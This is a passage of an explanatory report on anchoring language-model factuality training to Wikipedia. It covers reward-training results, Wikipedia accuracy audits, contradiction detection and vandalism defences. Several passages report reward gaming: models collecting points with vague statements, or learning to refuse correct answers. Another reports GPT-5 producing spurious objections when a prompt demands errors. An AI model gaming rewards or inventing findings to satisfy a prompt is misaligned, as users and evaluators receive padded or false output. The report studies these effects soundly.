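Chen and colleagues used ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming to check whether training a model to be careful about facts made it worse at other tasks. The binary reward barely changed the average score, which went from 61.6 to 62.2 for the larger model and from 58.7 to 58.2 for the smaller. Using VeriScore as the reward lowered the larger model's score from 54.7 to 42.2 on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the quality of open-ended answers. The binary reward lowered it only to 53.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that partial credit encourages a model to collect points with safe, vague statements.

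These figures may make the binary reward look slightly better than it is, because Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever a skill score fell by more than 10%. They therefore chose the model partly using the same tests on which they reported its results.

KnowRL did not clearly harm reasoning either. Averaged over five runs, GPQA accuracy rose from 45.5% to 47% for one model and from 45% to 48.9% for the other. School mathematics scores rose much more with the step-wise reward, from 65.2% to 89.5% for the Qwen base model, but Li and Ng had mixed about 8,000 mathematics problems into the training, so little of that gain can be credited to Wikipedia.

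### Successors and larger models

The three 2025 papers tested models of at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. KnowRL still reduced errors on SimpleQA at that size, from 83% to 68.3%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the binary reward and the VeriScore reward as its two baselines.

Developers have begun using related rewards in much larger systems. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information and runs a news agency, retrained the open model Qwen3.5-397B for professional work. The training included rewards for using sources faithfully and citing them accurately. The model's average score rose from 73 to 78.5, passing several recent flagship models, but its factuality score fell from 76.2 to 73.7. A smaller version's factuality score rose from 58.8 to 61.1. The company changed many other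 things at the same time, so neither factuality result isolates the effect of the rewards. The larger model's results do show that a strong model can improve at sourced professional work without becoming more factual in general.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which presents a medical model, also checks atomic claims during training. It makes the penalty for false claims depend on how well the answer performs the medical task, because under a plain penalty the model can learn to score well without being useful. Two other 2026 designs try to prevent padding or silence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a small amount from the reward for every claim, so a correct claim earns slightly less than a point and a wrong one loses that small amount. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewards long answers for covering the information a question calls for, using a checklist built from the question and,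 where there is one, a reference document. Neither design would catch an error in the reference text.

### What a gain measures

Suppose training makes a model agree with Wikipedia on ten more questions in every hundred, and a developer tests it with an answer key taken from Wikipedia. The model's score will rise by ten points whether or not Wikipedia is right, because the test measures only agreement with Wikipedia. If either Wikipedia or the original model was right on each of those ten questions, training raised true accuracy by six points if the original model was right on two of them, but lowered it by four if the original model was right on seven.

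Several of the results above come close to this situation. Li and Ng trained on HotpotQA questions with their Wikipedia passages. Of their three hallucination tests, HaluEval showed the largest gain, and its question-answering items also come from HotpotQA. The reference answers in TruthfulQA also draw partly on Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues rewarded agreement with a Wikipedia snapshot and trained partly on questions from NQ-Open, one of their five test sets. Wikipedia is right about most such questions, so much of the gain in fidelity is probably a gain in truth too. But the tests don't show how much, particularly since some Wikipedia-based tests contain contradictions.

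Changing the reference text can affect a model's factuality score more than changing its training. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's share of supported claims fell from 35.1% to 14%, presumably because many Wikipedia articles leave out details that other pages include. This drop was far larger than the change from any training method whose models wrote full-length answers. Two methods that ranked below the untrained model in the web check ranked above it in the Wikipedia check.

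GPQA provides a standard independent of the reference text, because experts wrote its questions and answers. Chen and colleagues trained on web pages, and their larger model's wrong answers on GPQA still fell from 50% to 28.3%. Its right answers fell from about 49% to 44% because it declined more than a quarter of the questions, but it did as well as before when it had to answer all of them. This is good evidence that the binary reward reduces falsehoods even when answers are judged by something other than its reference text. KnowRL's results on GPQA and competition mathematics are also scored against independent answers, as are Li and Ng's mathematics results, though these mostly test reasoning.

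Even an independent answer key does not show what happens where the corpus is wrong. Testing that would take a set of questions like the one about Châtellerault, on which the reference text is known to be mistaken and other evidence has settled the answer. None of the three 2025 papers reports such a test. Under the binary reward, an error in the table could teach a model to withhold the correct answer, even if it never repeated the false one. A model that knew the right date would score 0 for saying 1515 and 1 for saying "I don't know", so once it sometimes declined to answer, training would favour the refusals.

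## Accuracy audits: how often Wikipedia is wrong

To find out how often Wikipedia is wrong, researchers have asked experts to read articles, compared articles with textbooks, searched for statements that contradict each other and, more recently, used language models to look for mistakes. They found errors with every method, but each method measures something different, so the results can't be combined into a single error rate.

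### The comparison with Britannica

The best-known audit dates from December 2005, when the journal Nature compared science entries from the websites of Wikipedia and the Encyclopædia Britannica. Its news staff sent 50 pairs of entries to experts without telling them which encyclopedia each came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found 162 factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica. That is an average of 3.9 and 2.9 per article, according to *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005) in The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write about their own project. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept.

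Some entries were far worse than the average. Michael Gordin, a historian who had written a book about the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, found 19 errors in Wikipedia's Mendeleev entry and eight in Britannica's. Some were small, such as calling Mendeleev the 14th child in his family when he was the 13th. Wikipedia also misdescribed how his work related to that of the British chemist John Dalton. The difference between these two entries accounts for 11 of the 39 extra errors in Wikipedia's total.

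Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) called the study "completely without merit" and demanded a full retraction. Its most serious complaint was about the texts the journal sent to reviewers. One reviewer received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then criticized it for omitting material that the rest of the article covered. Another text, on the aldol reaction, a standard reaction in organic chemistry, combined passages from two Britannica articles with linking words that the journal's staff had apparently written.

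The journal's staff had also not asked reviewers for sources. One reviewer thought Britannica should have spelled the Italian town of Crotone "Crotona", and the journal counted this as an error, although the US government's list of place names also uses "Crotone". The company added that many supposed omissions were differences of opinion about what general readers need. It also criticized the journal for announcing that Wikipedia came close to Britannica when the journal's own figures showed a third more errors in Wikipedia.

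Nature (2006) rejected the accusations and said it was confident that the comparison was fair. It declined to retract the article, as The Scientist's *Heavyweight bout* reported. The journal acknowledged combining some Britannica texts but denied that this invalidated the result, and it argued that any reviewer mistakes did not favour either encyclopedia. When Britannica attacked the study in newspaper advertisements, Nature replied that it had given the company the numerical results and sample errors before publication, and that Britannica had said it could not comment on the comparison.

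Hiding the source from reviewers protects against favouritism but doesn't solve the problem with excerpts, because a reviewer who sees only an introduction will find things missing whoever published it. Most of this dispute concerns Britannica's 123 errors, but Wikipedia's 162 matter more to someone deciding whether to anchor a model to Wikipedia. That count rests on the same unchecked opinions, so some of the 162 may not have been errors, and the reviewers may have missed others. The study suggests that science articles on Wikipedia in 2005 had about four flaws each on average, and that roughly one in ten had a serious one. Editors have since spent two decades rewriting those articles.

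### Audits by subject

Later audits mostly covered one subject each. In a 2014 *PLOS ONE* study, researchers compared Wikipedia's pharmacology articles with a textbook and found them 99.7% accurate. The articles were less complete, containing 83.8% of the information the researchers looked for. Coverage was best for what a drug treats (91.3%) and worst for how the body absorbs and eliminates it (68%).

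An article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the same year reported a less reassuring result. It examined whether Wikipedia's pages on 22 prescription drugs included new safety warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration. Editors had added the warning within two weeks on 41% of the pages and later on another 23%. The remaining 36% still lacked it more than a year afterwards. Both findings can be true, because a page can agree with the textbook on everything it mentions and still omit a recent safety warning.

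Omissions also affect an anchored model differently from false statements. Under KnowRL's Wikipedia reward, a model's score drops when it gives a true warning that the drug's page omits. An accuracy figure of 99.7% does not account for such omissions.

Results outside medicine vary. In a 2012 study by Reavley and colleagues, experts rated Wikipedia's articles on mental health above those in Britannica and a psychiatry textbook on everything except readability. In 2011, the political scientist Adam Brown examined thousands of articles about candidates, elections and officeholders and found them generally accurate but with many omissions. A 2008 comparison in *Reference Services Review* found that Wikipedia's history entries were 80% accurate, compared with 95% to 96% for other reference works, but it covered only nine Wikipedia entries.

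The historian Roy Rosenzweig was more favourable in 2006, after comparing Wikipedia's biographies of 25 Americans with those in two other reference works. He found names, dates and events surprisingly accurate, and described some of the errors as widely held but false beliefs. These errors are especially hard to detect by comparing a model with Wikipedia, because a model trained on web pages that repeat the same false belief will give the same answer as the article, leaving no disagreement to investigate.

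These audits treat textbooks or expert opinion as correct, but the literature itself can be wrong. One check is to look for citations of papers that journals have retracted. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) summarises work by Shi, Yu and colleagues, who found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in Wikipedia's revision histories. They classed 71.6% as problematic because editors had either added them before the retraction or added them afterwards without mentioning it. These citations lasted a median of 1,344 days, or almost four years. Citations took longer to correct when other scientists had cited the paper more often. A retraction removes the evidence for the sentence citing the paper, but doesn't prove that the sentence is false.

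### Why the figures do not convert

Four errors per article can't be converted into a percentage of facts, because Nature did not report how many statements its reviewers read. Four errors would be 4% of an article with 100 statements but 1% of one with 400. Even if that number were known, omissions couldn't be included in the percentage, because a missing fact is not one of the statements on the page.

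Even with complete counts, the choice of unit changes the answer. Suppose a short article has 20 statements and a long one has 380, and each contains two false ones:

| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors per article | 2 |
| False statements as a share of all statements | 1% |
| Average of the two articles' error rates | 5.3% |
| Error rate if users ask only about the short article | 10% |

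The accuracy formula for an anchored model requires a figure like the last one, weighted by what people ask. None of these audits provides it, because they sampled articles or statements without regard to what users ask chatbots.

These counts also don't measure harm, which depends on where the errors fall, as in the earlier drug-dose example. The four serious errors that reviewers found in 42 articles can't be scaled up to other subjects, because a serious error in a dosage table does a different kind of harm from one in physics.

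### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

A different approach is to compare Wikipedia with itself. If two of its statements contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and the auditor doesn't have to be an expert to see that. But contradictory pairs are hard to find among billions of statements. Semnani and colleagues built a tool called CLAIRE to find them. It uses a language model that takes a single fact, searches Wikipedia for related passages and decides what to search for next. The model can also look up unfamiliar terms and check whether two people with the same name are the same person. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent with something else in Wikipedia.

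Some contradictions involve three articles. The article on Egyptian hieroglyphs dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. The article on writing identified that sentence as a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen. A list of early written languages dated the seal impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century BC. An editor who read only the first article would have had no reason to doubt the date.

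To estimate how common such conflicts are, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 atomic facts at random from the English Wikipedia snapshot of November 1, 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them as potentially inconsistent, and people confirmed 23. The estimate and its margin of error at 99% confidence are:

23/700 ≈ 3.3%

2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967/700) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The plausible range is therefore 1.6% to 5.0%, which Semnani and colleagues extrapolate to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million inconsistent facts in the whole encyclopedia. The title of Bayer's review says "at least 80 million", but 80 million is the midpoint of that range, not its lower end.

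Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because people checked only the facts that CLAIRE had flagged. If the tool missed a contradiction among the other 656, the estimate counts that fact as consistent, which makes the figure too low on average. But a sample of 700 could still happen to contain more contradictions than usual, so "at least 1.6%" is the safer reading.

The 3.3% figure is the share of Wikipedia's facts that are inconsistent with other statements in it, not the share that are false. In the Châtellerault case, the table gives 1492 and another article gives 1515, so a random sample could include the correct date, which would still count as inconsistent. If every contradiction paired one true statement with one false one, only about half of the inconsistent facts would be false. The proportion would be lower if single errors often contradicted several true statements, and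 higher if both sides were often wrong.

But the method cannot detect a false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts. It would probably miss popular misconceptions that editors have repeated consistently, as well as errors about obscure facts that appear in only one article. The true error rate could therefore be below 3.3% or well above it.

Publicity does not guarantee a correction either. Bayer noted in December 2025 that Wikipedia still had the wrong date for Châtellerault, after Semnani and colleagues had presented a paper that used the error as its main example. They took the example from FEVEROUS, a 2021 dataset, so the error had lasted at least four years.

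Semnani and colleagues also give figures by subject, from 5.6% for mathematics and 9.4% for technology to 14.3% for society and social sciences, 16.9% for everyday life and 17.7% for history. All five are higher than the overall 3.3%, so they probably measure something else. In an appendix, the researchers describe them as the distribution of "potentially inconsistent" claims, which suggests that they include unconfirmed flags. That may not fully explain the figures, because CLAIRE flagged only 6.3% of the whole sample. The researchers don't give the number of facts behind each percentage. If the figures are based on the 44 flagged facts, each subject has only a handful. They are a reason to study history articles more closely, but a developer should not use 17.7% as an error rate for history.

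### Contradictions in the tests

Researchers build many of their tests from Wikipedia, so its contradictions end up in the tests. Semnani and colleagues applied the same method to two test sets. In AmbigQA, whose questions are meant to have a unique answer in Wikipedia, 4.0% (±1.1) of the examples contradicted something else in the same snapshot. In FEVEROUS, other evidence in Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% (±0.5) of the claims that the dataset labels as supported.

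When AmbigQA's answer key contains the false side of a contradiction, a model loses a point for giving the true answer. Contradictions affect 4% of the test, and some of the training gains described earlier were under four points. A developer comparing two good models on such a test could easily be measuring which one has learned more of Wikipedia's mistakes.

Wikipedia's editors mark some of the conflicts with warning tags. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) collected about 1,200 articles with tags for contradictions within an article or between articles. They point out that people who prepare Wikipedia for training language models typically remove such tags. The models are then trained on disputed statements without the warnings that human readers see. However, Semnani and colleagues found that editors had since resolved many of the tagged cases, so the tags are an imperfect guide to the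 conflicts that remain.

### Helping editors find contradictions

CLAIRE works better as an assistant than as a judge. To test it and its competitors, Semnani and colleagues built WikiCollide, a collection of 955 facts, of which 331 (34.7%) contradict something else in Wikipedia. That share is not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole, because they drew the facts from about 50,000 articles that editors consider especially important and deliberately favoured suspicious ones. The collection does show what kinds of conflict to expect. Just over half of the conflicts (54.7%) involve numbers, and 23% are numbers that differ by only one unit, often in a date.

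On the half of WikiCollide reserved for final testing, CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the facts correctly. Labelling every fact consistent would have achieved 59%. Given one consistent and one inconsistent fact, CLAIRE gave the inconsistent one a higher inconsistency score about three times in four. Its typical mistakes included confusing people with the same name and treating rounding as a conflict. For example, one article put the five-cent subway fare of 1904 at $2 in 2023 money and another put it at $1.70, but careful annotators did not count this difference as a contradiction. CLAIRE ran on GPT-4o in these tests, so it might do considerably better with a current model.

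Semnani and colleagues then gave CLAIRE to eight experienced Wikipedia editors as a browser extension that highlights suspicious claims. Each editor spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with the extension, and 30 minutes on a different article with any other tools, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour on average with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight said it had increased their confidence.

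This is a promising result from a very small trial. The researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so an editor patrolling ordinary articles would probably see more false alarms. One participant was impressed that the tool flagged 126 inconsistencies in an article within a few minutes. But people confirmed only about half of the flagged facts in the random sample, so checking a list like that would take far longer than producing it. Other participants complained about false alarms and slow processing.

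### GPT-5 and the featured articles

Most of these audits either need experts or can detect only internal conflicts. A language model with web search can also compare an article with outside sources. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Tilman Bayer tried this on "featured" articles, which should have the fewest mistakes. Editors give this status to only about 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles, after reviewing them for accuracy, neutrality, completeness and style, and one appears on the main page each day. For 31 days from October 2025, Bayer asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5 with extended reasoning, to find at least one error in the day's featured article.

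Bayer, who has made more than 50,000 edits to Wikipedia since 2003, then checked each objection against the sources. At least one was valid in 28 of the 31 articles. The published table of verdicts covers 56 objections in all:

| Bayer's verdict | Objections |
|---|---|
| Valid, and Bayer corrected the article | 35 |
| Valid, but Bayer left the correction to others | 3 |
| Wrong | 13 |
| Inconclusive | 4 |
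| Not applicable | 1 |

GPT-5 was right in 38 of 56 cases, or 68%. Bayer thought a few of the valid objections were nitpicks but considered the vast majority serious and important to correct.

One error came from apparent vandalism in 2020, when an anonymous editor changed the number of floors in the summary box of the article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, to 70. The article's introduction gave 67. Over the next five years, neither the editors who maintain the article nor the readers who saw it on the main page fixed the number. Bayer found another bad edit from the same internet address in a different article, and it had also survived for more than five years.

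Most of the mistakes seem to have been honest. An editor tidying an article about a snooker tournament apparently misread "foul" as "four" and credited a player with needing four snookers. An unusual setting in a conversion template turned five miles into ten kilometres. The article on the historian Jozo Tomasevich stated that the Pelješac peninsula had no roads until 1946, although the source it cited mentions primitive roads from the early 19th century. A search for contradictions within Wikipedia could have caught the error about the skyscraper's floors, but someone had to open the source to find the one about the roads.

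GPT-5's mistakes were just as varied. It reported a missing hyphen that was there, and measured the distance from an archaeological site to the coast from the wrong point. Several times it seems to have misread the page's formatting. It also rejected a date in an ancient war because the Greek historian Polybius doesn't give one, but the article relied on a modern book that the model probably couldn't read. In the discussion below Bayer's article, an editor who writes about military history warned that online sources are often worse than printed ones, and that careless editors might "correct" good articles with bad material from the web.

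One of the inconclusive cases shows that a model can have good reason to flag a claim that follows Wikipedia's rules. The article on the actor Chris Pratt stated that *People* magazine had ranked him second on its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive. GPT-5 flagged this because the magazine names one winner and doesn't number the rest. Bayer thought the objection was probably correct, but the article cited a HuffPost story that clearly supported the ranking, as Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires.

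### What a demand for errors does to the sample

Bayer's prompt told the model to find "at least one error", which assumes that there is one. A model that tries to comply will offer its best candidate even if the page has no errors, so some of the 13 wrong objections may exist only because the prompt asked for them. Bayer's checking kept the wrong objections out of the count of 28 articles, but it could not correct for the prompt also encouraging small complaints that the model would not otherwise have raised.

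The prompt also makes the 68% hard to use elsewhere. The disagreement formula uses the rate at which the model is right when it and the corpus happen to differ, but here the model chose which claims to dispute after looking for evidence online. Without the instruction to find something, it might have raised fewer objections and been right about a larger share of them. It also usually stopped after one to three objections, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

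Counting articles with at least one error also produces alarming numbers from quite accurate text. If each statement has a chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, an article with *n* statements contains at least one error with probability:

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1% and an article has 230 statements, the chance that it contains at least one error is 90%, almost exactly Bayer's proportion. Long articles can therefore be 99% accurate and still nearly all contain a mistake. Featured articles tend to be long, which gives a diligent reader more chances to find an error.

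Several editors objected to Bayer's title because it seemed to cover all of Wikipedia's best articles. One pointed out that the articles chosen for the main page are more varied than featured articles as a whole and have usually won their status more recently. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion with errors would run from about 75% to 97%. Two readers tried the idea on articles they chose themselves. One ran Google's Gemini on a featured article about the warship SMS Pommern and found a real conflict, since the summary box listed 20 guns of one type and the text listed 22. The other checked a large article and found no errors, but did find one passage that could mislead.

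A better estimate would need statements drawn at random, a prompt that allows the answer "no error", and judges who don't know which version came from Wikipedia. In Bayer's experiment one person made all the decisions, and at least one is debatable. The article on the British fourpence coin had said that the fourpence and the same-sized threepence "could not co-exist". GPT-5 flagged this as an error because both had circulated for about ten years, and Bayer rewrote the sentence. An editor who checked the cited source replied that the original wording was fine, since people needed those ten years to discover the problem. The editor also said that Bayer's version added a doubt that wasn't in the source. By that editor's count, only 27 of the 31 articles had errors, and Bayer's correction had introduced a new one, which the editor fixed about five and a half hours later.

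## Edit histories: how vandalism is caught and what survives

Accuracy audits count errors in Wikipedia's articles but usually can't show how those errors got there. Researchers can use Wikipedia's public edit histories to study how errors enter the text and how long they last. The histories show that editors remove obvious damage quickly, but researchers can't reliably use them to estimate how much plausible false material remains.

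### What an edit log records

A revert usually restores an earlier version exactly, so software can detect reverts by looking for two identical versions with a different version between them. It does this by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from each version. *Wiki-Reliability* (Wong, Redi and Saez-Trumper, 2021) cites earlier research suggesting that this method finds 94% of reverts.

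Researchers can use the log to calculate the share of edits that editors revert and how long each revert took. With traffic data, they can also calculate how many readers were exposed. An error that lasts five minutes on a page with 100,000 views a day reaches about 350 readers, while one that lasts a year on a page with three views a day reaches about 1,100.

A false edit that nobody notices leaves no revert in the log. Suppose vandals make 100 false edits, and editors revert 90 within five minutes but never notice the other ten. The log will show 90 quick reverts, and the ten surviving edits will look the same as good ones.

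Many reverts also have nothing to do with vandalism. People undo their own edits while working on a page, and in an "edit war" two sides repeatedly undo each other, so some of the reverted edits are attempts to remove vandalism. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues studied Wikidata, the database of facts that supports Wikipedia. They removed self-reverts and edit-war reverts from their data, which eliminated 57.7% of the edits they had first labelled as reverted. To learn why editors reverted something, researchers generally have to read the edits. For *Editorial governance under pressure* (2026), a study of US politicians' pages during the 2024 election, researchers manually annotated more than 1,700 edits.

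### The layers of defence

An edit to Wikipedia can meet several defences, roughly in this order:

1. **Automatic filters** compare the edit with patterns that editors have written, such as common vandalism terms. They can stop it before it appears.
2. **Bots** revert edits that look like vandalism, often within seconds. ClueBot NG has done this on the English Wikipedia since 2010. One estimate from 2013 was that vandalism would last twice as long on average without it.
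3. **Scoring models** estimate how likely editors are to revert each edit, so that people can check the most suspicious ones first.
4. **Human patrollers** look through recent changes, often with programs that let them revert an edit and warn its author in a few clicks.
5. **Watchlists** notify editors of changes to articles they have chosen to follow.
6. **Page protection** limits editing to established accounts. On the English Wikipedia, the lightest common level requires an account at least four days old with ten edits, and a stricter one requires 30 days and 500 edits.

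Bot coverage varies greatly between languages. *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, on Wikimedia's technical work tracker, Phabricator, lists only nine Wikipedias with volunteer-maintained anti-vandalism bots. In early 2026, Wikimedia staff and volunteers found that the Bulgarian bot had not run since August 2025 and that the Portuguese one seemed to have been inactive since 2020.

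Human patrollers are also stretched. Wong and colleagues report about 200,000 edits a day on the English Wikipedia, and 41,000 active editors a month in 2020. Editors using watchlists are probably better at catching subtle errors, because they tend to follow subjects they know. But some articles have few followers, and even a well-maintained one can keep a bad edit for years, as the article on the New York skyscraper did. Protection does little for articles that get little attention, since administrators usually apply it only after visible trouble.

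### How a scoring model ranks edits

Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, built a scoring model for 47 languages. Their examples include an edit to the article on balaclavas, in which someone added that people wear them "so, people don't have to see your ugly face". The system handles such an edit as follows:

1. It compares the new version with the previous one and extracts the text that the editor inserted, changed or removed.
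2. Small language models, trained on past edits, score each piece of text for how much it resembles text that editors reverted. Another scores the article's title, because some subjects attract more trouble.
3. A final classifier combines these scores with other information, including the size of the edit, the language and whether the editor had logged in.
4. It produces a probability that someone will revert the edit, and patrollers can start with the highest.

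In a test on edits from a later week, the new model ranked an edit that editors reverted above one they didn't revert 88% of the time. ORES, the system Wikipedia was then using, did so 84% of the time.

The new model would reduce patrollers' work. Suppose 700 of 10,000 edits deserve a revert, close to the 7% rate in the test data. To find three-quarters of those 700, patrollers would have to check about 7,500 edits in random order, 2,400 in the order ORES gave, or 1,900 with the new model. Even with the new model, only 28% of the edits they checked would be ones that editors revert.

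The model learns from editors' past reverts, so it reproduces their habits, including their suspicion of people who have not logged in. Whether an editor had logged in influenced the model more than any other information. Editors reverted anonymous edits about eight times as often as those from registered users, but ORES flagged them 20 times as often. The new model reduced that ratio to 9.5. Unfair reverts can drive away newcomers, who might have become the patrollers Wikipedia needs.

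More importantly for accuracy, no step compares the edit with a source. An insult is easy to recognise from its wording, but a year changed from 1515 to 1492 still looks ordinary. The model also excludes edits that create new articles, so it can't catch an article that is invented from the start.

### What Wikimedia runs in 2026

Wikimedia now runs three "revert-risk" models. One works across languages without reading the text in any particular language, one is multilingual, and one is for Wikidata. Each has its own live stream of scores, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*. The Wikidata stream began in July 2026, and Wikimedia Enterprise also requests the Wikidata scores.

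On some Wikipedias, a program called Automoderator reverts any edit that scores above a set threshold, without waiting for a person. Under the multilingual model, local administrators can set the threshold anywhere from 0.85 to 1. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator* advises them to start with a high value such as 0.99 and lower it as they check for mistakes. Editors of the Ukrainian Wikipedia had turned Automoderator off after reviewing how often it reverted good edits under the older model.

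An Automoderator threshold that works in one language may fail in another. Staff had estimated from the Indonesian Wikipedia that a threshold of 0.87 would give an error rate of about 1%. They applied it to 4,508 edits made on the Simple English Wikipedia in the last week of January 2026. Automoderator would have reverted roughly 580 edits that week, or about 83 a day, but everyone on the site together had reverted only 509. Staff concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for that site, since its editors were unlikely to be missing so many bad edits.

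The existing bot on Simple English reverted far fewer edits, about 32 that week. Other people later undid 6.2% of those reverts, only about two, so the figure is weak evidence of the bot's usual error rate. The equivalent figure on the Romanian Wikipedia was 1.7%.

These tools also depend on servers that can fail. In February 2026, Wikimedia Phabricator recorded an incident in which editors could not use the scores to filter recent changes.

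### Why a low revert rate is ambiguous

A low revert rate could mean that a site has little vandalism or that few people are looking for it. If we ignore mistaken reverts, the rate is:

revert rate = share of edits that are bad × share of bad edits that editors catch

Two invented sites show the problem:

| | Bad edits | Share caught | Revert rate | Bad edits that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 4% | 90% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
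| Site B | 12% | 30% | 3.6% | 8.4% |

The sites have the same revert rate, but Site B keeps 21 times as many bad edits. To tell the sites apart, someone would have to check a sample of unreverted edits.

Real revert rates vary widely. The Wikidata study covers 4,842,495 revisions over the 24 months ending in September 2023. For changes to text, meaning the names and short descriptions attached to each entry, it reports a revert rate of 19% in English and 3.7% in Swedish. Trokhymovych and colleagues kept every reverted edit but only five others for each one, so neither figure is the true share of edits that people revert. This sampling would put the overall rate at one in six whatever the real rate was, before they removed self-reverts and edit wars.

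The comparison between languages is more reliable, provided the sampling removed the same share of the other edits in each language. The odds of a revert were about six times as high in English (19 to 81) as in Swedish (3.7 to 96.3). English entries may attract more vandals, or Swedish ones may have fewer people checking them. The two communities may also differ in how readily they undo well-meant edits.

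Trokhymovych and colleagues also report that vandalism lasts more than twice as long in non-English Wikidata text as in English text, which suggests weaker patrolling outside English. But they also find that non-English content is reverted at more than twice the rate of English content, which is hard to reconcile with the Swedish figure.

Wikipedia's language editions vary just as much. In the 2023 data, editors reverted 1% of edits in Esperanto and 27% in Hindi. Languages with more anonymous editing tended to have higher revert rates (a correlation of 0.62). Anonymous editors may cause more damage, or patrollers may be quicker to revert them.

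A developer choosing a corpus can't treat a low revert rate as evidence of accuracy. A small edition may have almost no reverts because its editors are experts who rarely disagree, or because nobody is checking the edits.

### How long hoaxes last

Hoaxes show more clearly what gets past Wikipedia's checks, because editors eventually identify some that survived. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted. New articles go through a separate patrol, in which trusted editors approve them or flag them as suspicious. These editors checked 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day.

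Kumar and colleagues measured how long each hoax lasted between this check and the moment someone flagged it:

| Time since patrol | Hoaxes flagged | Still unflagged, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 90% | 100 |
| One day | 92% | 80 |
| One week | 94% | 60 |
| One month | 96% | 40 |
| One year | About 99% | About 10 |

Patrollers catch most hoaxes almost immediately, but the longer a hoax survives, the more likely it is to keep surviving. A hoax that has survived its first day has a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

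If people create hoaxes at a steady rate, those that last more than a month make up at least 85% of the hoaxes online on an average day, although they are only 4% of the hoaxes created. Of every 1,000 hoaxes, ten last at least a year and another 30 last at least a month, so these 40 spend at least 4,550 days online in total. The other 960 spend at most about 800 days online in total.

Most hoaxes have few readers. Among those that lasted at least a week, the median hoax got three views a day, and 1% got 100 or more. But views accumulate while a hoax goes undetected, and 24 hoaxes collected more than 10,000 each.

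These figures exclude hoaxes that nobody had found. Kumar and colleagues ran their own detection software on Wikipedia's history, and it flagged an article about a supposed popcorn entrepreneur, Steve Moertel, that had lasted six years and 11 months. An editor confirmed the hoax and deleted the article. The true survival rate must therefore be higher than the table shows, though nobody knows by how much.

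### What separates the survivors

Kumar and colleagues compared 301 successful hoaxes with hoaxes that patrollers caught and with legitimate articles from the same dates. The successful hoaxes had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day.

| | Legitimate articles | Successful hoaxes | Hoaxes caught at patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 |
| Average share of plain text, without formatting or links | 58% | 71% | 92% |
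| Median links to other articles | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Title already appeared in another article | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Author registered within the previous hour | 3% | 25% | 60% |

Successful hoaxes looked more like ordinary Wikipedia articles than failed ones did. Appearance also misled editors into flagging some true articles as hoaxes. These articles tended to have few links and little formatting.

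Kumar and colleagues then showed people pairs of articles, one a successful hoax and the other legitimate, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. The two groups of articles had been matched for length, formatting and links. People were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect the shorter article, although the hoaxes were usually longer. A classifier that considered the article's appearance, its author's history and its connections to the rest of Wikipedia was right 86% of the time, but only 47% when it could use appearance alone.

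These results are ten years old, and language models can now produce long, neatly formatted articles in seconds, so an article's appearance is probably an even weaker guide today. Its author's record and its place among other articles should remain more useful.

### Obvious damage and plausible falsehood

Having several layers of defence helps less than one might expect, because they tend to miss the same edits. Suppose 95 of every 100 bad edits are obvious and five are plausible, and that an edit meets four layers, each of which catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the plausible ones. The number that gets through is:

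- Obvious: 95 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.01
- Plausible: 5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.3

The first layer catches 86% of the bad edits. If every later layer also caught 86% of what reached it, only about 0.04 in 100 bad edits would get through. In this example, over 80 times as many get through, and nearly all of them are plausible. Another layer of the same kind would hardly help, but a person who checked the cited source might catch many of these edits.

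Experienced editors can also find it hard to judge an edit. To test their Wikidata model, Trokhymovych and colleagues asked an experienced editor whether to keep or revert each of 1,000 edits. They chose edits from across the full range of risk scores, so the sample contained more suspicious edits than usual. The editor was unsure about 245 of the 1,000.

The Châtellerault error is closer to what Kumar and colleagues call "hoax facts", which are single false statements in otherwise genuine articles. Their hoax study leaves these out because Wikipedia has no way to mark one fact in a mostly correct article as false. Editors can put a warning on the whole page, but Wong and colleagues point out that a page without a warning may have a problem nobody has reviewed.

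In the best-known hoax, someone edited the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler in May 2005 to say that he was thought to have been involved in the Kennedy assassinations. The claim stayed there for about four months, until a friend of his noticed it.

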